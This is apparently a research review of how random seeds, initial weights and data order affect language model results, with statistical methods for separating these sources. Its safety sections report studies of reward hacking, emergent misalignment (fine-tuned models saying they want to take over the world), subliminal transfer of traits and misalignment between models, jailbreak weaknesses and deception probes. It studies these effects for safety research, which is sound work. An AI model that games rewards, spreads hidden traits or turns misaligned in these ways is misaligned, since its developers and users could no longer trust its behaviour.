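Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on four tasks. They paired each of 25 initialisations with each of 25 data orders on the three small tasks, and used 15 of each on the larger one, for 2,100 runs in total. Only the 2,048 weights of the new output layer started at random, while the other 340 million came from one pretrained BERT.

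Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two halves contribute about equally to the variation in scores. Their published standard deviations also allow a stronger conclusion:

| Task | All runs | Initial weights fixed | Data order fixed | Variance that neither half explains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 84% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 86% |
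| Grammar (CoLA) | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 68% |
| Sentiment (SST) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 73% |

On the paraphrase task, fixing the initial weights lowers the standard deviation from 0.061 to 0.058, which reduces the variance by about 10%. Fixing the data order reduces it by about 6%. The other 84% comes from the particular combination of weights and order, or from randomness that neither seed controls. These percentages are rough because the published figures are rounded averages, but on every task most of the variance comes from neither the initial weights alone nor the data order alone.

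Each combination of initial weights and data order ran only once, so we can't tell how much of this remainder would disappear if Dodge and colleagues repeated a run exactly. On the small tasks, much of the remainder comes from runs that failed partway through and did little better than always giving the most common answer. These failures produced two clear peaks in the scores on the paraphrase and entailment tasks. Whether a run failed must therefore have depended largely on the specific combination of weights and order, or on leftover randomness.

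Dodge and colleagues found a significant difference between the best and worst seeds on every task, for both initial weights and data order. But comparing the best and worst of 25 seeds is likely to produce a significant difference even when all seeds are equally good. After a standard correction for this selection, only two of the eight differences remain significant: initial weights on the paraphrase task and data order on the sentiment task. One initialisation ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth, which is better evidence that an initialisation can be good in general.

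Researchers sometimes accidentally vary only some of the randomness that a seed is meant to control. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports the spread over three seeds of a model that handles images and text, but explains that all three runs saw the data in the same order. The program had passed the seed to the generator that sets the initial weights and dropout, but not to the one that shuffles the data. The paper treats the reported spread as a minimum for the full effect of changing the seed. That is right on average, but an estimate from three runs could easily be too high or too low.

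### Separating the halves in pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works, so these results may not hold for pretraining, where every weight starts at random. PolyPythias seemed to offer a way to test this. It includes six runs with 160 million parameters in addition to its main runs. The model card, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, describes three of the six as changing only the data order and the other three only the initial weights.

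The second description appears to be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the runs and found that the three "weight-seed" networks have the same initial weights and data order as the original Pythia-160M, so they are effectively repeats of the original run.

This undermines a comparison in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, which traced how much different kinds of text contributed to learning over training and tentatively concluded that data order matters somewhat more than initial weights. If the weight-seed runs repeat the original run, they would look more alike than runs with different data orders, regardless of which factor matters more.

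Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one network picks up a preference from another through unrelated data. They used the data-seed runs and added two networks that share the original's data order but not its initial weights. They trained a teacher network to favour an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student network on those numbers. Control students learned from the numbers of a network without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

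| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights helped the preference spread much more than sharing a data order did, probably because the initial weights influence which hidden units and directions take on which roles. Two networks that start from the same weights may keep partly matching coordinates, so a change that encodes a preference in one has a similar effect in the other. If so, sharing initial weights could make circuits easier to match between runs even where it does little to make the runs behave alike.

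The pattern did not hold when Tang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo models, varying the training corpus instead of the data order. Of the students that shared only initial weights with the teacher, 37% exceeded the controls, the same percentage as those that shared neither weights nor corpus. Of those that shared only the corpus, 48% did. Changing the whole corpus may alter training so much that the shared initial weights have little remaining effect.

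Changing only the data order can lead two copies of a network to different solutions. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests this by copying a network, training the copies on differently shuffled data, and measuring the barrier between their final weights. Repeating the test with copies made later in training shows when data order stops separating them. For standard image networks this happens early in training, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny changes matter most at the start. Copies that share a short period of training as well as their initial weights are therefore more likely to reach the same solution than copies that share only their initial weights.

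Besides their full reruns, Chang and colleagues trained two billion-parameter language models, one sharing only the original model's initial weights and the other sharing only its data order. After safety training, neither matched the original's weaknesses to jailbreaks more closely than runs that differed in both. This is unsurprising, since sharing both had also made little difference.

### Running the same seed twice

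Chang and colleagues' full reruns differed almost as much as runs from separate seeds, but repeat runs of a smaller model were much closer. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports perplexities of 39.50 and 39.54 for two runs of a 79-million-parameter model with the same seed, while the spread between seeds was about 2. If repeat runs varied as much as runs from different seeds, two scores would be this close only 1–2% of the time.

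The studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Perplexity is an average over many tokens, and two runs can have the same average while disagreeing on individual cases. A shared data order might determine a network's overall quality, for instance through the text it trains on last, while rounding errors still change which prompts it gets wrong. Rounding errors may also have had less time to grow in the smaller model, or its software may have introduced fewer of them. One pair of runs can't distinguish these explanations.

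To measure all these effects together, researchers would need to pretrain a model with several sets of initial weights and several data orders, running each combination at least twice. Differences between the repeats would show how much of the variation comes from the hardware. Any remaining variation that neither the initial weights nor the data order explains separately would come from the interaction between them. Five sets of initial weights, five data orders and two repeats would take 50 runs, the same number as the main PolyPythias collection.

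## Safety findings in repeated training

Researchers looking for harmful behaviour in language models often repeat only the fine-tuning or the test. This takes little compute, but it can't show whether the result would hold after another pretraining run. For each safety finding, we therefore need to know which stage the researchers repeated, how many times, and what they changed between repeats.

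### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

In 2021, Sellam and colleagues used their 25 BERT runs to separate these stages unusually clearly. They studied coreference, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. For each run, they trained five small coreference networks on BERT's activations, leaving BERT's own weights unchanged. The five differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

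Every network was tested on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a network links each occupation to male or female pronouns and the balance of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A score of 0 means the two are uncorrelated.

Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each of the 25 BERT runs. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Some of that spread could come from the coreference training, so they also estimated what the spread would be if the pretraining run made no difference. In that case, five scores from one BERT run would be no more alike than any five scores from the whole collection. They therefore drew random sets of five scores, and the averages of these sets had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

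These two figures allow a rough split of the variance. Let P be the variance between BERT runs and C the variance between coreference networks trained on the same BERT. Averaging five networks on one BERT divides C by five but leaves P unchanged. Averaging five networks from random BERTs divides both by five:

P + C/5 = 0.11² = 0.0121

(P + C)/5 = 0.05² = 0.0025

The solution is P = 0.0120 and C = 0.0005, so about 96% of the variance in a single score comes from pretraining. Because the published standard deviations are rounded, the true share could be as low as 66%. Even then, pretraining would contribute about twice as much variance as the coreference training.

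As a further check, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 coreference networks on each of five BERT runs. Seed 1 stood apart from the rest, with an average score of 0.571. Seed 0 averaged 0.368, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). They tested seed 1 after seeing that it stood out, so the p-value is somewhat too low, and correcting for the ten possible pairs would raise it to 0.09. The comparison across all 25 runs is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking a pair.

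The runs' accuracy on the same sentences was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A developer who chose a run by its accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing about its bias.

To reduce gender bias, Sellam and colleagues trained each BERT model further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The bias score fell in most runs, by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001). But the scores before and after this training overlapped, so comparing one treated run with an untreated run from another seed could have suggested that the training increased bias.

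Differences between runs can also come from a poor test. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias in their Pythia runs on three benchmarks and found large differences between seeds, which they attribute to unreliable benchmarks with few or badly written questions rather than to real differences in bias. The same concern applies to Sellam and colleagues' test, which uses 60 occupations. Their design rules out the coreference training as the main cause of the spread, but the 25 runs might rank differently on another list of occupations.

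The pretraining run also mattered more on unusual inputs. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary questions, two networks gave the same answer 93.6% of the time if they came from the same BERT run and 90.1% if they came from different runs, a gap of 3.5 points. On sentences designed so that the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%, a gap of 6.4 points. The wider gap is a concern for safety because harmful behaviour often appears on inputs unlike those in the training data.

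### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would be likely to prefer them. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train the language model to get high scores. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

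They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

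The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Other reward models from the same pretraining run as the one used to choose gave the winning answers higher scores than reward models from different runs did. Some of the agreement within a pretraining run was therefore a shared mistake. When the researchers trained a language model to maximise the reward, the reward models disagreed more as training went on.

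One way to reduce reward hacking is to average the scores of several reward models, so that their separate mistakes partly cancel out. For summaries, the table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary one, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward models used (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

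Changing the fine-tuning seed gained 2.0 points, while changing the pretraining seed gained 4.7. The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a different kind of judge. Groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds again did better on summaries, but they did not differ significantly from groups with different fine-tuning seeds when choosing an assistant's replies.

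No run completed a full pass through the training text, so each seed changed the sample of text as well as the initial weights. The design therefore can't separate the effects of the two.

Some errors recurred across seeds. When an assistant was trained to maximise the average score from five reward models, the share of its replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training with three of the five models individually produced a similar rise. Summaries doubled in length under one reward, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers under another that rewarded factual accuracy. Averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. Such errors probably come from the preference data or the training recipe, so more seeds wouldn't help.

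*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that save computation by attaching several scoring layers to one shared network. If Eisenstein and colleagues' results carry over, these designs lose much of the benefit of an ensemble, because all the scoring layers share one pretraining run.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

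Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably the effect returns. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the two copies' average scores, which removes any harm that fine-tuning on code causes in general. These are the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed, with an asterisk marking significance:

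| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

They conclude that only two of the 12 models are consistently susceptible, but the difference between consistent and inconsistent models can be small. With seed 100, Qwen3-235B had an effect of 1.02 and Llama-3.1-70B had 0.99, but only Qwen3-235B's effect was significant. A threshold can make a small difference look like a difference in kind, as it can when counting the heads in a circuit.

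DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly had the largest effect with either seed. Two seeds are too few to rank the other four models, because their average effects ranged from 0.67 to 1.82, a spread of 1.15, and Llama's effect differed by 1.07 between seeds.

All five effects were larger with seed 200. If the seed had no common influence, all five differences would go in the same direction only one time in 16. The seed may have fixed something the models shared, such as the order of the code examples, but five models are too few to tell.

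The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early, because most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first seed would have stopped too late with the second.

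Changes to the data or the test can matter at least as much as the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets in another format without changing their content, for example by putting medical advice into code or insecure code into conversational advice. The rewritten versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the originals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

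Betley and colleagues' best-known result used eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report that the rate also depends on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Two studies may therefore report different rates for models that behave alike because they used different tests.

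Changing how fine-tuning proceeds has had less effect in at least one case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a solution that learned the task equally well without the broad misalignment. They didn't find a convincing one, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on an unlucky path through fine-tuning, at least for that dataset.

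Many papers make it hard to check how much the seed matters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats most experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. Three seeds are better than one, but the mean alone doesn't show how much the results varied between them.

None of these repeats changes the pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. But the models also differ in design, data and pretraining seed, and the comparison includes only one pretraining run of each, so it can't show how much of a model's susceptibility would return if its developer trained it again.

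### Do separate fine-tunings find the same direction?

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets represent misalignment in nearly the same way. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations can make it misbehave, and removing the direction can make it behave better. According to Li, Dai and colleagues, directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

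This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned models resemble each other, but they all started from the same weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that "what converges is a set of updates to a common starting point". If the original model already had a direction for harmful answers, every fine-tuning run could use it. A model from another pretraining run might have several such directions, or organise them differently.

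Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can still learn different directions. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on several datasets. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. A safety tool built from one fine-tuned model can therefore make another more misaligned.

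These comparisons change the dataset, not the seed, so they lack a baseline. If two fine-tunings on the same medical data with different seeds had a similarity of 0.78, then the 0.77 between medical and financial advice would be as high as we could expect. If they had a similarity of 0.99, then 0.77 would mean that the two datasets produced noticeably different directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues included this kind of control when they compared sparse autoencoders, and it changed how we should read their result.

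Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads shared across misaligned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once on each of three datasets and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, even one such head would be very unlikely.

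Haseeb and Tahir also showed that the selected heads contribute to the misaligned answers. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers reduced them much less or not at all. The shared heads were partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

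Some of the overlap comes from the method. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so the directions probably also reflect the style and content of those answers. That would make the rankings more alike. The replacement experiments are less open to this objection because they measure the models' own answers, though on only nine prompts. All three models also inherited their heads from one pretraining run, so the recurrence of head 1 of layer 21 doesn't show where to look in a Qwen model that has been pretrained again.

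Researchers can compare models with different pretraining by measuring the angles between directions within each model, since these angles don't depend on the choice of axes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for seven traits in several model families. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to point in similar ways, and away from those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern appeared in every family, most clearly in Gemma and least in Qwen. This pattern is coarse, since any model that separates good from bad conduct might show it, but the same comparison would work well on retrained copies.

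### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from unrelated data, is the clearest safety finding that depends on the starting weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, when student models trained on a teacher model's number sequences acquired traits such as a love of owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the condition for transfer as the teacher and student sharing a base model. This is a safety concern because misalignment can spread in the same way, and filtering the text for harmful content wouldn't catch it.

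Cloud and colleagues supported this with a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. We can follow the idea in a tiny network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂:

1. Teacher and student both start with the weights (0, 0). The trait is a high output on the input (2, 1), and at first both output 0.
2. One step of training on the trait moves the teacher to (0.2, 0.1). Its output on (2, 1) is now 0.5.
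3. The teacher labels an unrelated input, (1, 3). Its output there is also 0.5, while the student still outputs 0.
4. The student takes a small step to reduce this error. The step is the learning rate (0.1) times the error (0.5) times the input, or (0.05, 0.15).
5. On the trait input (2, 1), which the student has never seen, its output has risen from 0 to 0.25.

This happens because the teacher's answers differ from the student's only through the change that gave the teacher its trait. Correcting the student's error therefore moves it partly in the same direction. In a larger network, let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights and J the table that shows how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is then

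Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever inputs the student trains on, but it can be if the student starts elsewhere. If the student starts at (0, 1), its output on (1, 3) is 3 instead of 0.5, and the same kind of step lowers its output on the trait input from 1 to −0.25. Most of its error comes from the different starting point, not from the trait.

The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after long training. It shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer, but not that they are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that they are necessary, because only networks that start out alike will develop the same links between traits and patterns of numbers.

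Experiments by Tang and colleagues contradict that claim. Even among Pythia runs that shared neither initial weights nor data order, students exceeded every control more than eight times as often as expected by chance, although their preferences typically rose only slightly. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures.

Part of the signal is simple enough for a different network to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same run in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the preference in OLMo depended more on the order of the numbers.

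The training method also changes how much the starting weights matter. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. All the students' preferences shifted towards the teacher's favourite animal, and students that shared the teacher's pretraining run had no consistent advantage. These probabilities contain much more information than a list of numbers, including the probability the teacher assigns to the animal's name.

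Susceptibility to subliminal learning can differ between runs with the same recipe. In the Pythia runs, transfer through numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, but the timing and size of the rise varied from run to run. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral, and suggests finding out what makes Ministral different, since the vulnerability may be avoidable. That would be useful, but because runs with the same recipe can differ, the cause of a result from one Ministral run could be its design, its training data or its seed.

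### Effect, size and location

An effect can recur while its size or its place in the network changes. The table sorts the main findings by these three properties.

| Finding | What researchers repeated | Does the effect recur? | Does its size recur? | Does its internal location recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in BERT | Pretraining, 25 runs | Yes | No, scores range from 0.1 to 0.7 | Not measured |
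| Reward hacking | Pretraining, 5 runs per size, each fine-tuned 5 times | Yes for some errors, such as overuse of lists | Partly | Not measured |
| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | Fine-tuning, 2 runs per model | On both seeds in 2 of 12 models, on one seed in 3 | Varies up to threefold | Not measured across seeds |
| Misalignment direction | Fine-tuning on different datasets | Yes | Varies with the data | Similar for similar datasets and one base model |
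| Subliminal learning | Pretraining, several runs | Yes | No, far stronger within one run | Not measured |

The studies that repeated pretraining measured only behaviour, and the studies that looked inside the models repeated only the fine-tuning. They therefore don't show whether the locations that some safety tools depend on stay the same when pretraining is repeated. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect something, such as whether the model is lying. Another is the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that affects whether a model refuses a request.

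A deception probe trained on one run shouldn't work directly on another, because the two residual streams use different axes. Researchers can fit a new probe to each run, which tests whether the method works repeatedly. They can also align the two streams and transfer the old probe, which tests whether both runs represent deception in the same way. Success on the first test is enough for a developer who can collect new examples of deception after every training run, but the second would matter if such examples were scarce.

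Similar refusal behaviour wouldn't answer either question. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from different pretraining runs had partly different weaknesses to jailbreaks after the same safety training. All of them could have a refusal direction that still fails on different prompts in different models.

### One run of a frontier model

Researchers generally study the most capable models as single runs, because training another would cost too much. Collecting more answers from one run doesn't make up for the lack of other runs. Suppose a training recipe produces models that deceive users 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. Testing one run on 100 independent prompts adds a sampling error of about 3 points, so the total error in estimating the recipe's average is about 4.2 points. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error falls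 to 0.3 points, but the total error is still about 3 points.

Schreiber and Goldstein collected more than a million answers, but a second fine-tuning seed changed the conclusion for three of their 12 models. This matters for any claim that a training method makes models more honest, because the next model will come from a new run. Repeating the pretraining may be impossible, but repeating the fine-tuning is often affordable.

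## A multilevel model that separates runs from architectures

Most studies so far changed one thing at a time, and each reported its result on its own scale. A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, estimates several sources of variation together from one set of data. Sellam and colleagues did a small calculation of this kind when they split gender-bias scores into a pretraining part and a coreference part.

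### One measurement and its parts

Suppose researchers want to know how much networks depend on their induction heads. In every run, they find the head with the strongest induction pattern on repeated random tokens. They remove it, give the network ordinary prompts, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls. They choose the head by its attention pattern rather than its effect, so the choice doesn't automatically inflate the effect.

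Let y be the fall for architecture a, run r, prompt p and repeat k. The model is

y_arpk = μ + A_a + R_ar + P_p + AP_ap + RP_arp + ε_arpk

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ (overall mean) | The average fall over everything | 0.40 |
| A (architecture) | How far this architecture's average is from μ | +0.08 |
| R (run within architecture) | How far this run is from its architecture's average | −0.05 |
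| P (prompt) | How much this prompt raises the fall in every network | +0.10 |
| AP (architecture-by-prompt) | An extra effect of this prompt in all runs of this architecture | 0 |
| RP (run-by-prompt) | An extra effect of this prompt in this run only | −0.06 |
| ε (residual) | What changes when the same run gets the same prompt again | +0.03 |

The terms in the example add up to a fall of 0.50. Every term except μ is a random effect, modeled as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The purpose of fitting the model is to estimate the variances of these distributions, which are called the variance components.

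If the architectures also differ in their training recipe, the architecture term A includes the effect of the recipe. The run term R includes the effects of the initial weights, the data order, rounding errors, and mistakes in the analysis, such as picking the wrong head in one run.

The residual can be large even though a finished network is nearly deterministic, because interventions often involve random choices. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B as a control. The score was 36% with the first analysis seed but averaged 8% over eight more seeds, with a range of 0.7% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the score for the same control barely changed with the seed.

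### Nested and crossed effects

Runs are nested within architectures because each run uses only one architecture. Run 3 of a transformer and run 3 of a Mamba network are different networks. Prompts are crossed with runs because every run can receive every prompt.

In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the model is:

```
effect ~ 1 + (1 | architecture) + (1 | architecture:run)
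           + (1 | prompt) + (1 | architecture:prompt)
           + (1 | architecture:run:prompt)
```

The first 1 is the overall mean, and `(1 | x)` gives each value of x its own random deviation. lme4 adds the residual automatically. A colon combines labels, so `architecture:run` treats the transformer's run 3 and Mamba's run 3 as different runs. If a researcher numbers the runs from 1 to 10 within each architecture and writes `(1 | run)`, lme4 gives every run numbered 3 the same deviation. Giving each run a unique name prevents this mistake.

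Estimating the last term, the interaction between run and prompt, requires repeated measurements. With only one score for each run on each prompt, there is no way to tell whether a surprising score comes from the interaction or from the residual. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models' scores across languages, leaves out its highest interaction for this reason. *Machine individuality* (2026) could estimate the interaction between words and models because each model rated each word several times.

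Without repeats, the researcher should drop the last term and treat the residual as a combination of both effects. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that such a residual "should not be described as pure repeat noise".

The same problem arises one level up when there is only one run per architecture, because A and R then always appear as a sum. An architecture variance of 0.010 with a run variance of 0.006 fits the data as well as 0.001 with 0.015. More prompts can't help, because every prompt goes to the same run. Software may still print two separate variances, but only their total is meaningful. The three Qwen2.5 models in He and colleagues' study have this problem, since there is one run at each size.

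### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers train ten runs of each of several architectures and test every run once on the same 200 prompts. The true variances are:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.010 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Run within architecture | 0.006 | 0.08 | 10% |
| Run-by-prompt | 0.012 | 0.11 | 21% |
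| Residual | 0.030 | 0.17 | 52% |

The architecture-by-prompt variance is zero. The prompt term also cancels in any comparison, because a prompt that increases the fall in every network raises all the averages equally.

Averaging one run's scores over 200 prompts divides the last two variances by 200 but leaves the run variance alone. The average therefore differs from its architecture's true average with a variance of

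0.006 + (0.012 + 0.030)/200 = 0.006 + 0.00021 = 0.00621

Nearly all of this error comes from the run. If researchers compare one run of each architecture, the architecture accounts for 0.010/(0.010 + 0.00621), or 62%, of the variation between the averages. With ten runs each, the error variance falls to 0.000621 and the architecture's share rises to 94%.

With one score per run and prompt, the run-by-prompt and residual variances can't be separated, but this calculation needs only their sum. Separate estimates would help someone decide whether to repeat each measurement, because repeats reduce only the residual variance.

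The standard error of each architecture's average score is √(0.00621/10), or 0.025. Leaving prompts aside, the variance of scores within one architecture is 0.006 + 0.012 + 0.030 = 0.048, so treating its 2,000 scores as independent would give a standard error of √(0.048/2,000), or 0.005, which is too small. The 2,000 scores give only as much information about the architecture as 77 independent scores would.

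Suppose two architectures have averages that differ by 0.05. The difference is about seven standard errors under the wrong calculation, which looks conclusive, but only 1.4 under the right one, so two identical architectures could easily produce it.

In practice the variances are unknown, but with balanced data we can estimate them from the observed averages. The sample variance of run averages within an architecture estimates 0.00621. The sample variance of the architectures' ten-run averages estimates 0.010 + 0.000621, and subtracting a tenth of the first figure leaves 0.010. lme4 normally uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which gives the same answer here unless the subtraction comes out negative, in which case the REML estimate of the architecture variance is zero. REML also works when some runs or prompts are missing.

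### What "62% comes from the architecture" means

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between groups. It is also the expected correlation between two measurements from the same group. In the example, two scores from different runs of one architecture correlate at 0.010/0.058, or 0.17, and two scores from the same run on different prompts correlate at 0.016/0.058, or 0.28.

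So for the same networks, the architecture accounts for 17%, 62% or 94% of the variation, depending on whether we compare single scores, run averages or ten-run averages. A paper that reports such a percentage has to specify what it compared. The most useful figures for comparing seed with architecture are the variances themselves, 0.006 for the seed and 0.010 for the architecture, because they don't depend on how many prompts or runs the researchers used.

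Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend mixed models for comparing machine-learning systems and measure reliability with a version of the intraclass correlation. Their main example is a method for fine-tuning BART, a pretrained language model, to summarise news articles. They scored the summaries with Rouge, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

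With the best settings for each, the new method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 44.72 to 44.15 on Rouge-1, the version that counts single words. Hagmann and colleagues then trained the new method with all 30 combinations of three penalty strengths, two kinds of noise and five seeds. Over these settings it averaged only 41.06 and lost. They split the variance of its scores as follows:

| Source | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L |
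|---|---|---|---|
| Article summarised | 55.8% | 62.7% | 47.9% |
| Penalty strength | 15.0% | 8.3% | 28.4% |
| Seed | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Kind of noise | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Residual | 27.1% | 28.3% | 23.4% |

The first row is their reliability coefficient, because they treat articles as the things to tell apart and everything else as error. Reliability is therefore moderate on two measures and poor on the third. Someone studying architectures would instead put the architecture variance in the numerator and treat differences between prompts as a nuisance.

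Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, and it is a negligible share of the variance between single summaries. But the seed variance on Rouge-1 is 0.00012, a standard deviation of 1.1 points on the usual 100-point scale, which is about twice the new method's winning margin. Averaging over more articles doesn't reduce the seed variance. The estimate is rough because it comes from five seeds. All five runs start from one pretrained BART, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

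### Does "seed 3" mean anything?

The seed row in that table also misses most of the variation specific to individual runs. Six runs used each seed number, one for each combination of penalty and noise, and the model gives all six the same seed effect, with no separate term for each run. If one run went badly for reasons the other five didn't share, most of that difference went into the residual. Adding `(1 | penalty:noise:seed)` would give each run its own deviation.

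Whether to give a seed number a shared effect depends on what the runs that use it have in common. *DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) used the same ten seeds for three algorithms that learn to classify images from a few examples, with 9,000 training runs in all. Its model gave each seed one effect across all the algorithms. The standard deviation of the seed effects was only 0.6 points of accuracy, compared with 4.2 for the choice of training settings, but it was clearly different from zero. A seed can have a real effect across different algorithms if, for instance, it selects the same training examples for each.

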